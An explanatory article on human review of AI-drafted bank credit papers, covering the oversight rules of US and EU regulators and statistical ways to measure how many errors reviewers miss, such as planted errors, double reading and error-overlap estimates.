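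The OCC framework of November 2026 covers generative AI, but it guides examiners and places no new duties on banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains its two forms of oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. Signing a credit paper is the first kind if the signature comes before the decision. Steptoe adds that naming a reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight if that person lacks the information, authority or practical ability to intervene.

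In October 2026, US regulators were asking banks whether humans remain involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they don't apply yet. For systems it classes as high-risk, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

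The Act's credit category covers people, not companies, so a loan to a haulage company would normally fall outside it. But if a bank in the EU used AI to judge whether four directors could honour their personal guarantees, its lawyers would have to consider whether that counts as assessing the directors' creditworthiness.

### Accuracy or accountability

Sceptics of human sign-off can point to the physicians in Biro's study, who missed most of the planted errors yet considered the drafts safe. On this view, a signature mainly determines whom to blame. It may even make things worse, because the committee reads a signed paper less critically and the AI's supplier can say that a person approved everything.

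Defenders of human review can reply that between a quarter and a third of the physicians caught each error, and that their patients would have received a better reply. DeepFact's specialists also became much more accurate when they had time, sources and an AI that challenged their verdicts. Tim Burdick, a family physician who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, doesn't foresee the system ever replying to patients without a clinician editing the message first.

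Accountability can improve accuracy, since someone who may have to explain a mistake to a judge or a regulator has a reason to look for it. But this works only if the person has the time and records to find it. An officer who has half an hour and the accounts for only one year out of three cannot find out what happened in the other two, and the threat of punishment may only encourage the officer to write more cautiously.

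Much of the disagreement comes from treating sign-off as a single thing. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the checks a person makes before signing, while the signature adds someone who can answer for them. A bank can get both by having the signature cover specific checks. The haulier's reviewer could write:

> I recalculated earnings and the debt multiple from three years of audited accounts, searched the paper for every point on the committee's list, and compared the terms with the current lending policy. I did not inspect the lorries or check their valuation. The review took seven hours, and I had authority to stop the paper.

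The committee could then ask for an independent valuation of the lorries before accepting them as security. If an error appeared later, the bank could find out whether the reviewer had missed it or had never agreed to check for it.

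## Measuring how many errors the review misses

A reviewer's signed statement records which checks were made, but not how many errors they missed. Suppose reviewers found 42 material errors in a bank's last 100 AI-drafted credit papers. The review works well if the drafts contained 45 such errors and badly if they contained 200, but the reviewers' records would look the same in both cases.

### Planting known errors

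A bank can test its human reviewers with planted errors, just as it can test an AI reviewer. The detection rate is:

> d = planted errors found ÷ errors planted

Suppose the bank plants 40 errors over several months, one per paper, and a reviewer finds 28. The detection rate is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%. With so few errors, luck matters a good deal. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of true detection rates that fit the result:

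> (d + z²/2n ± z√(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The reviewer's interval runs from about 55% to 82%. With 160 planted errors and the same detection rate, it would run from about 62% to 77%. The formula treats each error as a separate test. But planting ten errors in one paper is less informative than planting one in each of ten papers, because a reviewer who was tired when reading that one paper might miss all ten.

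The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many errors the drafts contained to begin with:

> errors in the drafts ≈ real errors found ÷ d

If reviewers found 42 real errors and their detection rate is 70%, the 100 drafts contained about 60 errors, or 0.6 per draft, and about 18 remain. Across the interval for the detection rate, the number remaining could be anywhere from 9 to 34.

Planted errors need careful design because this estimate assumes they are as hard to find as real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on research manuscripts, has useful patterns, such as changing a number in the introduction so that it contradicts the results, or reversing a conclusion but leaving the statements that support the original one. In the haulier's paper, someone could change the audited earnings in the summary and leave the correct figure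 in the financial tables. The bank should also delete some material points.

Results for different kinds of error should stay separate. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information taken from published studies and asked a language model to check it. The model flagged one of ten wrong dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It did not flag swapped columns or rows, and it cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. Newer models would probably do better, but a single average would still hide a weakness in detecting one kind of error.

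The bank also has to count false alarms. It must restore the original draft as soon as the reviewer signs, so that no planted error reaches the committee.

### Planted errors at airports and in a hospital

Airports have run this kind of test for years. Software projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals the test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

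Screeners who found more of the projected items were also more likely to catch people with real prohibited items in their bags, so the tests measure a relevant skill. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items, 79%, than of the projected ones, some of which look artificial. If planted errors in credit papers are also easier to find than real ones, more than 18 errors remain in the bank's 100 papers.

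Comparing individual reviewers takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison, provided the tests were hard enough. Comparisons with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, needed 214 tests on average. A credit officer who met two planted errors a month would take more than four years to reach 100. The bank can learn much sooner how well its reviewers perform as a group.

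Average scores at the airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%. If a bank always planted a wrong earnings figure, its reviewers would likewise learn to check earnings.

Who runs the tests also matters. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had local staff send people through checkpoints with prohibited items, then hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests at most of the airports, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016). The first results supported the agency's suspicion that local staff had not kept the tests secret. A bank's credit department should therefore not run its own tests.

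Undercover federal investigators have reported far worse results. Security Magazine cites an ABC News report that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who put a later failure rate near 80%. Both figures come from press reports, not published data. The investigators also hid items on their bodies, whereas the European figure covers only baggage. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the testers hid and where.

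Reviewers may also do better in a test than in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%.

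In the session, half the cases showed cancer, compared with about 1% in daily work. Evans and colleagues think people miss more of what they rarely see, but the setting also changed, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. Either way, a bank that gathers its reviewers for a test day will probably overestimate their detection rate. It should instead plant errors in ordinary work, rarely enough that reviewers don't expect them.

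### Whether a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers miss errors independently, the share that both miss is:

> m = m₁ × m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each misses alone. Suppose a second reviewer checks the same 40 planted errors and also misses 12. Independent reviewers would both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

The bank doesn't have to assume independence, because it can compare the two lists. Suppose 8 of the 12 errors that each reviewer missed are the same. Then both reviewers missed 8 of the 40, or 20%. At that rate, if 100 drafts contain 60 errors, 12 will remain in the papers, instead of the roughly 5 expected under independence. One reviewer alone would leave 18, so the second removes 6 errors rather than the 13 that the formula predicts.

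Two reviewers' misses can be closer to independent than this. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which people read abstracts to pick out relevant medical studies. Single reviewers missed 13.4% of the relevant studies. If two reviewers' misses were independent, pairs would have missed 1.8%, and real pairs missed 2.5%. Many of these misses may have been lapses of attention, which two people seldom have on the same abstract. The misses of credit officers with the same training may be less independent.

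The trial also doesn't give a miss rate that a bank can apply to its own reviews. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports an earlier review in which single screening missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%.

The choice of second reader matters too. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies in which a second radiologist reread scans. The two readings differed in 0.4% to 22% of cases, and second readers with a narrower specialism generally changed more reports. Not every change corrects an error, but the pattern gives a bank some reason to choose a second reader with different expertise. The same comparison of lists works for AI reviewers, which often make the same errors.

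### Sampling papers after release

Planted errors test only for problems that somebody thought of planting. To look for others, an auditor can take a random sample of released papers and review each one again from the sources. If the auditor finds no serious error in n papers, the upper 95% bound on the share with a serious error is:

> 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of 300 released papers contains no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all released papers with a serious error is about 1%. If that share were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no such papers only about 5% of the time.

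The bound holds only if auditors recognise every flawed paper they read. If they recognise just 70%, it rises to about 1.4%. Either way, it doesn't cover errors that only missing files would reveal. Auditing 300 papers at seven hours each takes 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

The American College of Radiology runs a programme, RADPEER, in which a second physician rereads a random share of examinations. According to *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, the two readings typically disagree in fewer than 10% of cases, and most disagreements have no clinical importance. Rereading 5% of the examinations in just five categories would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year. The second reader knows who did the first reading and may be that person's subordinate, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

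Busy reviewers may not finish the sample. In the pilot study *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists reread 76% of the cases chosen for them (1,705 of 2,241), and one completed only 26%. If auditors at a bank skip the longest papers, the papers they do check are no longer a random sample, and the formula doesn't apply.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

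Two reviewers who check the same real papers separately can give an estimate of the errors neither found, without any planted ones. If the first finds a errors, the second finds b, and c of them are the same, then:

> total errors ≈ a × b ÷ c

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and both find 10 of the same ones. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests that the second reviewer found about half of all the errors. If 15 errors are half of the total, the total is 30. The reviewers found 25 different errors between them, so about 5 remain.

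Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the formula to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it for proofreaders in 1975. It depends on the two reviewers finding errors independently, and the estimate is too low when both find the same easy ones. Suppose the papers contain 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones. The first reviewer finds 16 easy and 4 hard, and the second finds 12 easy and 3 hard. Their totals are again 20 and 15, and if they find errors independently within each group, they will have about 10 in common. The formula still gives an estimate of 30 errors, although there are 40.

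The estimate can also be too high. If an accountant checks mainly figures and a lawyer checks mainly guarantees, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will predict many hidden errors that don't exist.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method requires knowing which errors each person found alone and which they both found. If the second reviewer opens a draft that the first has already corrected, the bank can't tell which of the corrected errors the second would also have found.

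### Agreement between reviewers

Banks may find it easier to measure how often reviewers agree than how often they are right. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 papers and either pass a paper or return it for correction:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer returns |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 84 | 6 |
| First reviewer returns | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 papers. But each passes 90% of papers, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

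> κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree, and C is the share expected by chance, so kappa is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Here C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If each reviewer had returned half the papers, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. Comparing kappas from two departments is therefore misleading if one returns far more papers than the other.

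Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are accurate, because both can miss the same error. Suppose 15 of the 84 papers that both reviewers passed leave out a major customer's notice. All 15 still count as agreements. The bank could even raise kappa by training its reviewers to overlook the same things.

When a paper has a right answer, one of two opposite verdicts on it must be wrong. The reviewers gave opposite verdicts on 12 papers, so at least 12 of their 200 verdicts were wrong. The table cannot show how many others were wrong.

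### When there is no agreed answer

If competent officers disagree about which guarantees are disproportionate, an institution cannot plant a disproportionate guarantee as a known error. It might instead count only errors that nobody could dispute, as the US Board of Veterans' Appeals did.

The board decides appeals over veterans' benefits, and staff attorneys check a random sample of its draft decisions. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), they count only "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. In fiscal year 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the newer of the board's two appeal systems, and the board reported an accuracy rate of 91.9%.

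Veterans can appeal the board's decisions to a court. From 2019 to 2022 the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases it received, most often because the board had not explained its decision adequately. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because appealed cases are more doubtful than average. But *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by Daniel Ho and David Marcus for SIEPR, compares the verdicts of the board's attorneys and the court on the same decisions. The attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. The court reversed or sent back three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had cleared.

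The review didn't improve the decisions much either. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Because the attorneys chose the cases they reviewed at random, the comparison with unreviewed cases is strong evidence. Ho and colleagues blame the programme's design, since finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy rate that the board wanted to report.

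The board's sample gave a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points a year. A larger sample would not have helped, because the definition of an error excluded most of what the court objected to. Similarly, a bank that counted only breaches of the debt cap as errors could report excellent accuracy even if its guarantees were indefensible.

For questions such as proportionality, a bank can measure consistency instead. It can run a noise audit, or give an officer the same paper twice, disguised and several months apart. If the officer asks for two guarantors in March and four in September on the same facts, the bank can see that the judgements are inconsistent without knowing the right answer. The GAO recommended that the veterans' board study the consistency of its decisions, and the board disagreed.

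The bank can also record how often the credit committee changes terms that a reviewer approved, and why. A low rate is hard to interpret, because the committee may have checked the terms and agreed with them, or may have trusted the reviewer's signature without checking.

Loan outcomes take the longest to provide evidence. The bank can see which loans failed, how much the guarantees recovered, and which borrowers went elsewhere because of the terms. But if the haulier repays, the bank will not know whether the haulier would also have repaid with two guarantors. These records become informative over hundreds of loans, especially if officers wrote down at the time what they expected each term to achieve.

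### How deep the review should go

With these measurements, a bank can decide how much checking to pay for. Another check is worth making, on average, if:

> E × g × L > K

E is the number of material errors in a typical draft, g is the extra share of them that the check would catch, L is the average loss from an error that gets through, and K is the cost of the check, including time spent on false alarms.

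Suppose an error costs the bank £5,000 on average, and a full review costs £560 (seven hours at £80 an hour). The first reviewer catches 70% of 0.6 errors, which saves 0.6 × 0.7 × £5,000, or £2,100, far more than the review costs.

Whether a second full review is worth paying for depends on how many of the same errors both reviewers miss. If their misses were independent, the second review would catch another 21% of the errors and save £630, slightly more than it costs. If both reviewers miss the same 8 of 40 errors, the second review catches only another 10% and saves £300, which is less than it costs the bank. A short check aimed at the shared misses could do better. If an hour spent searching for the points on the committee's standing list caught another 5% of the errors, it would save £150 and cost £80.

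The bank must also decide which papers to review in full. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which is about checking the answers of AI systems, gives a formula for the error rate among items that nobody reviews:

> unreviewed error rate = p × (1 − R) ÷ (1 − b)

p is the share of all items with an error, b is the share sent for review, and R is the share of the flawed items that this selection includes. Suppose 10% of 1,000 small-loan papers are flawed, and the bank has time to review 20% of them. If its method of selection picks up 60% of the flawed papers, the error rate among the rest is 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 5%. Choosing at random would leave it at 10%. The reviewed papers are not free of errors either. The selection sends 60 flawed papers to reviewers, and if they miss the problem in 30% of these, another 18 go out on top of the 40 that nobody read.

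The bank should decide on a tolerable error rate before it sees the results. In *Human review*, its guidance on human checks of AI decisions, the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator) expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers supply misleading information to see whether the human review is meaningful.

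An average loss is a poor guide when a few errors could be disastrous. L should also include harm to borrowers and guarantors, as well as to the bank. For the haulier, if a typical missed error raised the chance of default by one percentage point, and a default cost the bank half of the £12m, each missed error would cost £60,000 on average. A second reviewer who caught only another 10% of the errors would then save £3,600 on average and cost £560, so this paper should have one.
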